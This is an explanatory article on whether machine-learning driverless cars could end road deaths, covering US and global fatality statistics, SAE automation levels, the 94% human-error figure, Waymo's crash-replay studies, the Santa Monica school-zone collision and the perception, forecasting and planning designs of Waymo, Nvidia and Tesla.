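# Can machine learning make driverless cars reliable enough to end road deaths?

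## Road deaths, automated driving and what "eliminate" means

In a driverless car, a computer does all the driving and nobody sits at the wheel. Much of the software comes from machine learning, which means engineers fit a program to a very large number of recorded examples instead of writing each rule by hand. Several companies already sell taxi rides in such cars in American and Chinese cities. Cars run by Waymo, the largest American operator, have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the streets it serves. The larger hope is that such software could end road deaths. How far off that is depends largely on what "end" means and on how rarely human drivers kill anyone now.

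### How often people die on the roads

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, counts a road death when someone, inside or outside the vehicle, dies within 30 days of a motor vehicle crash on a public road. By that definition, an estimated 36,640 people died in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). That was 6.7% fewer than the year before. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles that year, so the rate was 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, the second lowest on record. NHTSA's latest estimate, in *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (November 2026), is 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026, at a rate of 1.02.

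The 2025 rate works out to about one death for every 91 million miles. Someone who drove 12,000 miles a year would need about 7,600 years to cover that distance. The average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober and careful driver presumably does better. Per mile, human drivers are very reliable at avoiding deaths, although people often talk about them as if they were bad at driving. The toll is large because they drive so many miles in total.

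The World Health Organization's (WHO) newest figure for road deaths worldwide is 1.16 million in 2025, about thirty times the American total, according to its *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026). This figure is less certain than the American one. Health Policy Watch's *World commits to cut traffic deaths* reported an estimate of 1.34 million for 2023 from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. Two years of progress could hardly explain the gap, since iRAP's *WHO new data* shows that, by WHO's own data, yearly deaths fell only 9% between 2011 and 2025. (The 21% in WHO's headline is the fall in deaths per head of population.) More than half of those killed were walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle, and 92% of road deaths happen in low- and middle-income countries, according to WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026).

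### Driver assistance and automated driving

Most of the industry uses the driving automation terms set by SAE International, an engineers' association, and NHTSA recognises the same scheme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles*. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, which differ in how they divide driving between the human and the system.

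| Level | SAE's name | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | At most warns, or brakes for a moment in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest of the driving and watches the road |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and steps in at once when necessary |
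| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Does all the driving, within set conditions | Need not watch, but must take over on request |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | Does all the driving within set conditions, and reaches a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong | Rides as a passenger, or is not there |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Same as Level 4, wherever a typical human driver could cope | Rides as a passenger, or is not there |

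The most important division for safety is between Level 2 and Level 3. At Levels 1 and 2, a person drives with help from the car. People commonly call both levels driver assistance, although SAE uses that name only for Level 1. From Level 3 up, the hardware and software together form an automated driving system (ADS), which performs the whole driving task without human supervision. Driverless taxis are Level 4.

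The manufacturer assigns the level according to how it designed the system and what it expects of the user, so a higher level does not mean a better system. An observer could not work out the level from the car's behaviour on the road. Under SAE International's scheme, a driver who stops watching the road while driver assistance is on is still the driver. Automatic emergency braking does not count towards a level because it acts only for a moment, so a Level 0 car may well brake by itself.

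A "driverless" car may still get help from a person. In remote assistance, someone at a distance gives the ADS information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops because an object in its lane looks too big to drive over. The remote assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. The ADS steers and brakes throughout. If the remote person steered, SAE would call it remote driving, which is not automation.

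Every system from Level 1 to Level 4 also has an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its makers designed it to work. The domain can include road type, speed, weather, time of day and clear lane markings, and the system works as designed only while every condition holds. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that may drive only on one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks reached Level 4 decades ago because their domain is so simple. "Level 4" alone therefore describes little of what a car can do. Waymo's northernmost service area is Denver, and Tesla offers driverless rides only in Texas and Florida, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). Kara Kockelman, a civil engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told the station that mild weather could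 be part of the attraction.

*Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) put Waymo's fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, and Texas Public Radio reported more than 1,500 Tesla vehicles on the Texas register in November. The main operators in China include Baidu, which runs Apollo Go, and Pony.ai. The investor page *Pony AI Aktie* (2026) lists 2,768 Pony.ai vehicles at the end of September. The counts for Waymo, Tesla and Pony.ai add up to more than the world total of about 8,000 driverless taxis given in Dnews' *Ο παγκόσμιος στόλος Robotaxi έφτασε περίπου τα 8.000 οχήματα*, a Greek news report that cites the International Energy Agency.

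Driver assistance is far more common. Dnews, again citing the agency, reported that about half of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 had a Level 2 system. In China the share had reached 70.5% by July 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development* (2026). The safety record of these cars is poor evidence for driverless cars, because it also depends on the human driver. For example, imagine that a Level 2 system made a mistake that would be fatal if uncorrected once every 100,000 miles, and the driver caught 999 of every 1,000 such mistakes. There would be one fatal crash per 100 million miles, slightly better than the American average. Without the driver, the same software would have a fatal crash every 100,000 miles. Nobody can work out from the combined record how safe the software is on its own without knowing how many mistakes the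 driver caught.

The two kinds of system also drive different miles. A driver chooses when to use driver assistance and can switch it off when the road gets difficult, so many of the hardest miles are missing from its record. An ADS in a driverless taxi has to handle whatever its domain contains. However, manufacturers design Level 3 and Level 4 systems to enforce the limits of their domains, and SAE International doesn't expect driver assistance to do this. A clean record for driverless taxis in Phoenix is hardly evidence of how well car owners supervise a Level 2 system on a country road at night. The NHTSA order that requires companies to report crashes names the two kinds of system separately, and anyone reading crash figures should check which kind they cover.

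### Reliability as a failure rate

A claim that a car is reliable means little unless it specifies a type of failure, a distance and a set of driving conditions. The failure rate is the expected number of those failures per mile, or per hour, of driving in those conditions. The failure rate for human driving in the United States in 2025, counting deaths as failures, was 1.10 per 100 million miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about one death every three million hours.

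The number of failures depends on what counts as a failure, even when the crashes are the same. For the first half of 2026, the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 18,460 deaths, while NHTSA gives 16,750. Most of this 10% gap probably comes from different definitions, since the Council, an American non-profit, includes people who die up to 100 days after the crash and deaths on private ground such as car parks and driveways. Some of the gap may be error, as both figures are early estimates. The Council's first figure for the same months of 2024 was about 3% too high, according to the National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates*. The definition of failure matters more for driverless cars. A car that freezes at a junction has failed as a taxi without hurting anyone, and a fleet could have such failures every day and still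 have a very low death rate.

Empty miles also complicate comparisons of deaths per vehicle mile. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. Because an empty car has no occupants who could die in a crash, such a fleet would tend to show fewer deaths per vehicle mile than private cars even if its crashes were just as frequent and severe.

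Death rates also vary with conditions. NHTSA estimates that the 2025 rate ranged from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. The national rate was 1.08 in 2014 and 1.38 in 2021. An automated system no safer than the average Rhode Island driver would look like a major improvement if it were compared with drivers in New Mexico. A fair comparison therefore needs a human benchmark, meaning the crash rate of human-driven vehicles on comparable roads.

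No driver, human or machine, has a failure rate of exactly zero, so "eliminate" has to mean a rate so low that hardly any deaths result from all the driving people do. The expected number of deaths is the death rate per mile times the miles driven. If an ADS ten times safer than today's average driver drove all 3.3 trillion miles Americans drive each year, about 3,700 people a year would still die. If it were a hundred times safer, about 370 would. Reducing the expected number to one death a year would mean cutting today's rate by a factor of roughly 36,600, to one death in 3.3 trillion miles. Showing by test driving that a car had reached that rate is a separate problem.

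### Three readings of "eliminate fatalities"

In those sums, "eliminate" meant ending every road death. Companies and regulators often mean something narrower. Suppose someone driving an ordinary car far above the speed limit hits the back of a driverless car stopped at a red light, and dies.

If the promise was that an ADS would cause no deaths, this crash did not break it, because the car was where it should have been, doing what it should have done. Tesla makes a similar claim about injuries. Its website, Texas Public Radio reported, says its driverless taxis have caused none since their launch in mid-2025. Such claims depend on who decides what caused a crash, and the decision is not always as easy as it is at a red light. If the driverless car had been stopped in a fast lane because its software could not interpret some roadworks, reasonable people would disagree about what killed the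 speeding driver. A company that judges the cause of its own crashes has an obvious interest in the answer.

If the promise was that nobody would die in a crash involving an ADS, it has failed. Involvement is much easier to count than cause, and NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* requires reports of certain crashes "involving" these systems, regardless of fault. But software alone could not keep this promise while people still drive on the same roads, because a stationary car surrounded by traffic may have no room to avoid being hit. Counting involvement can also miss deaths that an ADS may have caused, for example if a driverless car brakes for no reason and two cars behind it swerve and hit each other without touching it.

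If the promise was that nobody would die on the roads at all, it has failed, and it would also have failed if the speeding driver had hit a tree. Most people would take "ending road deaths" to mean this. It is also the aim of public campaigns such as Vision Zero and the Road to Zero Coalition, which is led by the National Safety Council and has a target date of 2050. Reaching that goal depends on the quality of the ADS and, to a large extent, on who else is still driving. If the 5,500 or so cars of Waymo and Tesla each covered 50,000 miles a year, they would account for about one in every 12,000 miles driven in the United States. Average human drivers would have about three deaths over that distance, so even perfect software in all those cars would barely reduce the national total of 36,640.

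The limits are different outside rich countries. Motorcyclists make up nearly a third of the world's road deaths, according to WHO. Automated cars could spare the riders whom human drivers now hit, but they could not save a rider who loses control on an empty bend. Nor could any improvement to the driverless car have saved the driver who died at the red light. An ADS in that driver's own car might have prevented the crash if it had kept to the speed limit and detected the stationary car in time.

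## The argument that removing human error would remove road deaths

The argument that automation could end road deaths treats nearly every crash like the speeding driver's at the red light, as a human mistake that software would not have made. It needs four premises:

1. Human drivers' errors cause most fatal crashes.
2. An ADS would not make those errors.
3. An ADS would not add fatal errors of its own.
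4. ADSs would replace human driving nearly everywhere.

Short versions of the argument often stop after the first premise and attach a number to it, which is 94%.

### Where the 94% figure comes from

The 94% figure comes from the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey, for which investigators working for NHTSA gathered evidence at crash scenes between 2005 and 2007. NHTSA's fact sheet *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) summarizes the results. The sample of 5,470 crashes involving light vehicles was weighted to represent about 2.19 million nationwide. The investigators normally gave each crash one "critical reason", which they assigned to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in about 2%, and to the environment, such as slick roads, in about 2%. The reason was unknown in the remaining 2%.

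A critical reason is the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact, and it is often the last failure in a chain of causes. In the same fact sheet, NHTSA warns readers not to treat it as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) objected that people quote the figure without this warning, as if human error alone explained 94% of crashes.

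For example, a man might cross an unlit main road at night because the nearest crossing is half a mile away. A driver travelling at the speed limit glances at the dashboard, looks up too late and hits him. The critical reason would be the driver's inattention, so the crash would count towards the 94%, even though a street lamp, a lower speed limit or a nearer crossing might also have saved the man.

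The objection is correct about causes, but it weakens the case for automation less than one might expect. A crash can have several necessary causes, and removing any one of them prevents it. If an attentive machine would have seen the man in time, it would have saved him, even though a street lamp would have too. The case is weaker for crashes where the investigator recorded a driver error but even a perfect driver in the same place could not have avoided the crash. NHTSA's list of errors includes "inadequate surveillance" and false assumptions about what other people would do, and some of the drivers who made these errors presumably had very little information. A hedge that hid the other car from a person might also hide it from an ADS.

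The figure also comes from a survey of crashes that needed a tow truck and brought out the emergency medical services. Nearly all of those kill nobody, whereas the premise is about fatal crashes. The survey may also understate mechanical faults, because the investigators inspected the vehicles mainly from outside. Even so, different driving could very probably have prevented most fatal crashes, though not necessarily all, and the first premise doesn't have to mean more than that. If vehicles and the environment accounted for the same 4% share of deaths as of the crashes surveyed, they would account for roughly 1,500 of the 36,640 US road deaths in 2025.

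### Which errors better sensing would prevent

Drivers make several kinds of error, and a machine would not necessarily be better at avoiding all of them. Of the driver-related critical reasons for crashes, NHTSA classed 41% as recognition errors, such as distraction or not looking properly. Another 33% were bad decisions, such as driving too fast for the conditions, 11% were poor control of the car, and 7% were sleep and similar failures.

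In 2020 Alexandra Mueller and two colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American car insurers fund, used the same survey to estimate how many crashes would remain if every vehicle drove itself. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) describes how they did it. They read the files of more than 5,000 crashes and sorted the drivers' contributions into five groups:

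- sensing and perceiving, which included distraction and blocked views
- predicting, such as misjudging a gap or another driver's intentions
- planning and deciding, such as speeding or following too closely
- executing a manoeuvre, such as overcorrecting a skid
- incapacitation by alcohol, drugs, illness or sleep

They then assumed that automated cars would see better than people and could never be drunk or asleep, but would otherwise take the same risks as people. Such cars would prevent the 23% of crashes that came from perception errors alone and the 10% with an incapacitated driver, about a third in total, but only if their sensors worked perfectly and their systems never malfunctioned. IIHS's *Human error and self-driving cars* (2020) breaks down the rest: 61% of all crashes involved poor driving decisions (a broad label that also covers misjudging other drivers), 4% had unknown causes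 and 2% came from vehicle failure.

Reuters' *Self-driving cars could only prevent a third of US crashes, study shows* (2020) also reported the industry's reply. Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a consortium of self-driving companies and researchers, said the IIHS team had wrongly assumed that automated cars could prevent only crashes due to perception and incapacitation. The consortium put the share of avoidable crashes at about 72%.

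The two sides disagreed less than that headline suggests. IIHS itself said the other two-thirds might well be preventable if designers put safety ahead of speed and convenience. Planning and deciding errors contributed to about 40% of the crashes, and designers can choose a car's speed and following distance. Waymo, the largest American operator, designs its cars not to exceed the speed limit, so the IIHS assumption was wrong for Waymo on that point. As a forecast, the "third" is out of date, since Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

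The study's division of errors is still useful. A designer can decide that a car will never speed, but correctly predicting whether the cyclist ahead is about to turn takes skill, and whether software has that skill has to be tested. Choosing safety can also make rides longer, because the car slows down whenever it is unsure, and IIHS expected that riders' preferences would sometimes conflict with safety.

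### Waymo's replay of fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo tested the second premise more directly in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021), whose six authors all worked for the company. They searched police records from Chandler, Arizona, a city near Phoenix where Waymo's driverless taxis already ran, and found 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017, 91 of them with usable material. An outside engineering firm, which did not know who had ordered the work or what it was for, reconstructed how everyone had moved before the impact. The Waymo team then reran the crashes in a simulator, with the company's driving software in place of one of the human drivers.

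They replaced the two parties to each crash separately. The initiator is the road user whose surprising action starts the conflict, such as a driver who turns left across oncoming traffic. The responder is the one who has to react, in this example the oncoming driver. The labels don't indicate fault.

If the driver being replaced was doing 20 mph over the limit, a car keeping to the limit from the same starting place would reach the junction later and might miss the other vehicle by luck. The team therefore started Waymo's car at a point from which the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted. The other vehicle took no avoiding action, even if its real driver had, which made the test harder. The team ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

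The software could replace only drivers of light vehicles without trailers, on mapped roads with limits of 45 mph or less. That left 72 crashes and 91 simulations. When Waymo's software replaced the driver who initiated the crash, it avoided the collision in all 52 simulations. When it replaced the driver who had to respond, it avoided 32 of 39, or 82%. In four more, it still crashed but less severely, after a vehicle turned left across its path at the last moment. The impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph in one of these, but only from 43 to 35 in another. In the last three, nothing changed because another vehicle hit Waymo's car from behind, once while it was stopped at a red light.

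The 100% result is less impressive than it looks because much of it follows from the software's design. The human initiators had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned without a big enough gap, and software written to stop at red lights will normally do so. Still, the premise requires only that the software avoid such errors, and the simulations support it for these crashes.

The 82% figure is more informative, because a responder has to deal with somebody else's mistake. In 20 of the 32 avoided collisions, Waymo's car never had to brake hard or swerve, because it had already taken a milder step such as slowing down early. It faced a real emergency in 16 cases and avoided a collision in 12 of them.

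Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, replayed those 16 emergencies with a simulated human driver. Their model, NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on the conflict), represents a sober driver who is always looking at the danger. They say that no real person drives that consistently. NIEON avoided 10 of the 16 collisions and cut the risk of serious injury by 84%. The software avoided 12 and cut the risk by 93%.

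Scanlon and colleagues explain that NIEON copies everything the ADS did before the conflict began, including its speed, so the comparison covers only reactions. Taken together, the two sets of results imply that a perfectly attentive human who had driven as carefully as Waymo's car up to that point would have avoided 30 of the 39 collisions, and the software would have avoided 32. Most of the benefit came from ordinary caution and paying attention, and only two cases depended on reacting faster than an alert person.

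There are good reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Waymo tested its own product in its own simulator. The roads were dry in every case, and the simulated sensors performed at their average level. Each crash was reconstructed only once, often from little more than a police report. The simulator included trees and buildings that could block the car's view but left out most other traffic, so other vehicles could rarely hide a hazard or block the car's escape. Some of the avoided junction crashes were near misses that slightly different timing might have turned into collisions. With only 39 cases, a true success rate anywhere from about two-thirds to nine-tenths would fit the result by the usual statistical standard.

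### The Santa Monica collision: fast reaction and prior caution

A collision in January 2026 shows why the difference between reacting quickly and driving carefully matters. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. At about 8:30 on a school morning in Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and turned, now empty, into a side street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth, ran between it and the large SUV in front, and crossed into the path of the Waymo car, which was doing 17 mph. The car braked but still hit her. She got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

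Waymo published its own account, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), within days. The company said that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo did not name the model, but the description fits NIEON.

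If those figures are right, the software's reaction was much better than a person's. But a little less speed beforehand would have done even more. When a car brakes at a constant rate over a fixed distance, the square of its speed always falls by the same amount:

17² − 6² = 289 − 36 = 253

A car braking from 15.9 mph would have stopped in the same distance, so Waymo's car was only about 1 mph too fast to avoid hitting her.

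This simplified calculation assumes that braking is constant and begins at the same point on the road, and that the child is in the same place when the car reaches her. In reality, a slower car would have arrived a moment later, when she would have been somewhere else. It would also have travelled less distance before its brakes took hold, leaving more room to stop. Waymo's speeds are approximate, and because the impact was "under" 6 mph, the true threshold may be slightly above 15.9 mph.

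The same calculation for the modelled human gives 17² − 14² = 93, compared with 253. If both braked equally hard, the human's later start left only a little over a third of the braking distance. To stop in that distance, the human would have had to be driving at roughly 10 mph. Drivers can make up for slow reactions by driving more slowly, and some do. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of automated vehicles, pointed out in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

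Koopman objects that Waymo's comparison starts too late. He told Axios that a careful and competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off and never needed a panic stop, or would have taken another street. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues more generally that a crash can be physically unavoidable in its last second even though a careful driver would not have had it. NIEON cannot test this because the simulated human is given the ADS's speed, even when the ADS enters a risky street too fast.

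NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation, five days after the collision, into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It also mentions a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in the area. According to the NTSB, the crash happened in a 25 mph school zone and the car was well within the limit. But a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. By the same calculation, at 15 mph the car would have stopped with about a tenth of its braking distance to spare. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it issued its findings in March.

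William Riggs of the University of San Francisco says in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that many human drivers speed in school zones and that a faster car would have done far more harm. Even a driver going the legal 25 mph and reacting as quickly as the software would have hit the girl at about 19 mph. So Waymo's car probably did better than many real drivers would have, and worse than a very careful one. The first comparison matters most if the goal is fewer deaths than today, but the second matters more if the goal is none, because it shows that there was still room to improve.

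Waymo has since built a model that could take prior caution into account. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD (Reference Driver), which it developed with the Dutch university TU Delft. The model can simulate how a competent driver avoids getting into a conflict at all. The research behind it, *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025), covers three situations: a car ahead that brakes, an oncoming car that strays across, and a car that fails to give way at a junction. None of them involves a pedestrian.

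### Errors of the software's own

The third premise, that an ADS would not add fatal errors of its own, is the one the Chandler study offers no evidence for. Every case in it is a fatal crash that a human driver failed to avoid, so the sample could not include situations that people handle without thinking but the software gets badly wrong. Scanlon and colleagues say that they did not test crashes an ADS might start, and that its failures may differ from a human driver's. Driverless cars have already made some mistakes that people hardly ever make.

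Removing human error would end road deaths only if the software made no fatal errors of its own. Software that never repeated a human error but made one new fatal error every billion miles would be a great improvement, since American drivers now have about eleven deaths over that distance. But if it did all the country's driving, it would still kill about 3,300 people a year.

The most direct test of the premise would be a count of the crashes that driverless cars start, with someone other than the operator deciding who started them. The overall crash rate is easier to get, but it combines the effects of the human errors that automation removes and the new errors it adds. A large fall in that rate shows that automation prevents more crashes than it adds, but not that the new errors are few enough to ignore. Injury crashes are far more common than fatal ones, so a fault that rarely occurs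 but nearly always kills would barely affect the injury figures.

Engineers can also look for new errors before they hurt anyone. Waymo says it uses hazard analysis, which works through the ways each part of the system could fail, and billions of miles of simulated driving. Finding some faults this way doesn't prove that none are left. Because the cars share software, a flaw in an ADS is present in every car that runs the same version, whereas one driver's confusion at an odd junction normally has no effect on other drivers. A clean record could therefore end suddenly if something changed on the roads and the whole fleet met it in the same week.

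### Roads shared with human drivers

The fourth premise is about how much driving ADSs take over. Halving the number of human drivers would cut crashes between vehicles by more than half, because an automated car can also avoid some of the crashes that humans start. The Chandler results allow a rough calculation.

Let *p* be the share of miles that automated cars drive. Assume that they never start a crash, and that as responders they avoid 82% of the crashes other drivers start. A human is then the initiator in a share 1 − *p* of the original crashes. If the responder is also human, which has probability 1 − *p*, the crash happens as before. If the responder is automated, which has probability *p*, 18% of the crashes still happen. The share of two-vehicle crashes that remains is:

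(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *p*) + 0.18*p*] = (1 − *p*)(1 − 0.82*p*)

The 82% is a little high here because it includes 13 cases initiated by a pedestrian or cyclist, all of which the software avoided. In the responder cases between motor vehicles, the software avoided 19 of 26, or 73%. The table gives both figures.

| Share of miles automated | Two-vehicle crashes remaining (responder avoids 82%) | Two-vehicle crashes remaining (responder avoids 73%) |
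|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.6% | 83.4% |
| 50% | 29.5% | 31.7% |
| 90% | 2.6% | 3.4% |

The early gains are disproportionately large, since automating a tenth of the miles removes about a sixth of the crashes. The skill of the driver responding to a conflict matters fairly little. Crashes continue because human drivers keep initiating them, and eliminating 99% of two-vehicle crashes would require automating about 95% of all miles.

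The model spreads automated cars evenly over all roads and hours, while the real ones are in a few cities. It applies a success rate from slow, dry streets in one Arizona suburb to every road. It assumes that people drive the same way around driverless cars as around each other, and that cheap automated rides don't increase the total miles driven. It also counts crashes rather than deaths, and assumes that the third premise is true.

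The assumption most likely to mislead is that the remaining human drivers would be average. People who enjoy driving fast might well be among the last to give up driving. If the last tenth of miles belonged to drivers three times as likely as average to start a crash, 7.9% of two-vehicle crashes would remain instead of 2.6%. The share could also fall below 2.6% if people who drink were the most eager to let a car take them home.

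The software avoided none of the three rear-end crashes in Chandler. On real roads, injury crashes involving Waymo's cars are 96% below the human benchmark for vehicles meeting at junctions but only 48% below it for rear-end crashes, according to Waymo. Rear-end crashes will fall mainly as the cars behind become automated too.

At present *p* is tiny. If Waymo's and Tesla's cars cover about one in every 12,000 American miles, then by the formula they reduce two-vehicle crashes nationally by about 0.015%. Even *p* = 100% would not end road deaths. Of the 90 initiators in the Chandler records, 64 were driving a light vehicle without a trailer, and at least 20 of the other 26 were walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle. An ADS can respond to these people but can't take their place. Five of the 91 crashes involved a motorcycle and no other moving vehicle.

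## How machine learning perceives, predicts and plans

To avoid the mistakes human drivers make, a driverless car's software must turn sensor readings into safe steering and braking many times a second. How engineers train that software affects which human errors it eliminates and which new errors it might introduce.

### One second of driving past a parked van

Suppose an ADS is driving a car at 25 mph along a street where a cyclist is passing a van parked on the right, near the edge of the car's lane. Each second, the car travels about 37 feet, and a typical learned system goes from sensor readings to steering about ten times.

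Each cycle starts with the sensors. Cameras record colour and detail, lidar measures shape and distance with laser pulses, and radar measures speed and works through heavy rain and fog, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Sensing needs little machine learning, but it removes one kind of human error because the sensors cover every direction all the time, while a driver checking the mirror can miss a cyclist.

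The software then combines the sensor readings, for instance by matching lidar distances to the camera pixels that show the same object. Programmers used to choose what to record about an object, such as its type, its speed and whether a turn signal was on. Waymo's software now learns its own way of describing each object, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, which draws on an interview with Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov. The description is probably a list of numbers, some of which might reflect details that a programmer could easily have left out, such as the angle of a cyclist's head.

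Detection identifies the object as a cyclist. Tracking matches her to the cyclist in earlier readings, so the car can estimate her speed and direction and continue to account for her if the van hides her for half a second. Networks learn detection from recorded drives in which people, or increasingly other software, have labelled each object. Reliable detection would remove many of the recognition errors that made up 41% of the driver errors in the American crash survey, but it would not reveal a child standing entirely behind the van.

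Next comes forecasting. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, describe a Waymo research model that takes in the road layout, the traffic lights and five seconds of everyone's movements, and predicts the next eleven seconds for eight road users together. It divides motion into small standard moves and predicts the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. If *S* is the scene and *A*ₜ is everyone's moves at step *t*, the probability of a whole future is:

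p(*A*₁, …, *A*_T | *S*) = p(*A*₁ | *S*) × p(*A*₂ | *A*₁, *S*) × … × p(*A*_T | *A*₁, …, *A*_T₋₁, *S*)

Because each factor depends on the earlier moves, a forecast can include an oncoming car braking in response to the cyclist swinging out. The researchers draw 64 such futures and group them into 12, each with a probability. For the cyclist, the result might be a 93% chance that she rides straight on, 5% that she swings out to avoid an opening door, and 2% that she stops. Training data for this step are plentiful because the recording shows what everyone did next, so nobody has to mark the right forecast. Human drivers make errors at this step when they misjudge gaps or make false assumptions about what other people will do.

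The software must then choose a path. A 5% chance that the cyclist swings out is too high to ignore, so a good plan is to slow down and leave her more room, even though she will most likely ride straight on. For simulated tests, Baniodeh and colleagues had their model generate 128 possible paths and picked the one closest on average to all the others, with a bonus for making progress. The simulated car followed that path for a tenth of a second and then planned again. This rule has no penalty for hitting the cyclist, so the car gives her room only because the human drivers in the training data did. Learned planning could still prevent many bad decisions, such as driving too fast for the street, if the training examples come from careful drivers or another part of the system enforces caution.

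Finally, control turns the path into steering and braking. The network in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper by the chip company Nvidia, outputs an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second. In Nvidia's simulator, a conventional controller then follows the resulting path. Conventional engineering does this job well and can, without any learning, prevent errors such as overcorrecting a skid.

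### Separate modules and end-to-end networks

Engineers can build these steps as separate modules, each with its own training data and tests. If the car passes too close to the cyclist, they can check whether detection missed her, the forecast gave the swerve too low a probability, or the planner failed to account for the swerve. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said in a talk quoted by Understanding AI that the company once worked this way because it made debugging much easier.

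A modular system can lose useful information between modules. If the detection module passes on only "cyclist, 12 mph, heading north", the forecasting module can't use the cyclist's glance over her shoulder. An end-to-end system instead uses one network, or several connected ones, trained to turn sensor readings into driving. In *Alpamayo-R1*, Nvidia argues that engineers then don't have to design the interfaces between modules, and that all the parts improve together. Tesla's Elluswamy also argues that judgement is hard to write down as rules. In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he gives the examples of whether to drive around a puddle and whether to briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. He says Tesla's network learns such judgements from human driving.

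Waymo replies that a pure end-to-end network is a black box, so its decisions are hard to explain and its safety is hard to prove. Dolgov told Understanding AI that such a design is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

In practice, the two approaches have become similar. Dragomir Anguelov, who leads research at Waymo, points out that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a system, not how many parts it has. During training, corrections for wrong output can pass back through three connected networks as easily as through one. Waymo trains its system this way but also has it produce a readable list of objects, which engineers can test separately.

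That list of objects seems to matter more for safety than the number of networks. It lets engineers discover that the car failed to detect a cyclist, even if it happened to pass her safely. Waymo's cars also have a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. This check is less independent if it shares inputs with the planner. If both relied on the same list of objects, the check would approve a path through a cyclist missing from the list.

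### Waymo's, Nvidia's and Tesla's designs

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "foundation model" with three parts. A fast network combines camera, lidar and radar data and lists the objects. A slower vision-language model, which handles images and text together and was trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. Both feed a third network, which forecasts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car. In Waymo's example, a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lane beside it is clear. The fast network might find enough space to pass, while the vision-language model would recognize the fire and prompt the car to turn round or take another route. The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to copy it.

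Waymo doesn't let the vision-language model control the car directly. It says such models are too slow and judge positions poorly. Nvidia gives its language model a more central role. Alpamayo-R1 takes in camera images and the car's recent movements and writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, for example that it is moving right because of construction barriers. A second network then produces a path for about the next six seconds. It starts from random numbers and adjusts them in five or ten steps until they form a smooth path, which takes about 9 milliseconds. Writing the path out piece by piece, as a language model writes words, would take 222 milliseconds.

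The whole process takes 99 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor, 70 of which are spent generating the explanation. At 25 mph, the car travels about two and a half feet in those 70 milliseconds, which could matter if a child runs out from behind the van but would hardly matter at a confusing set of roadworks.

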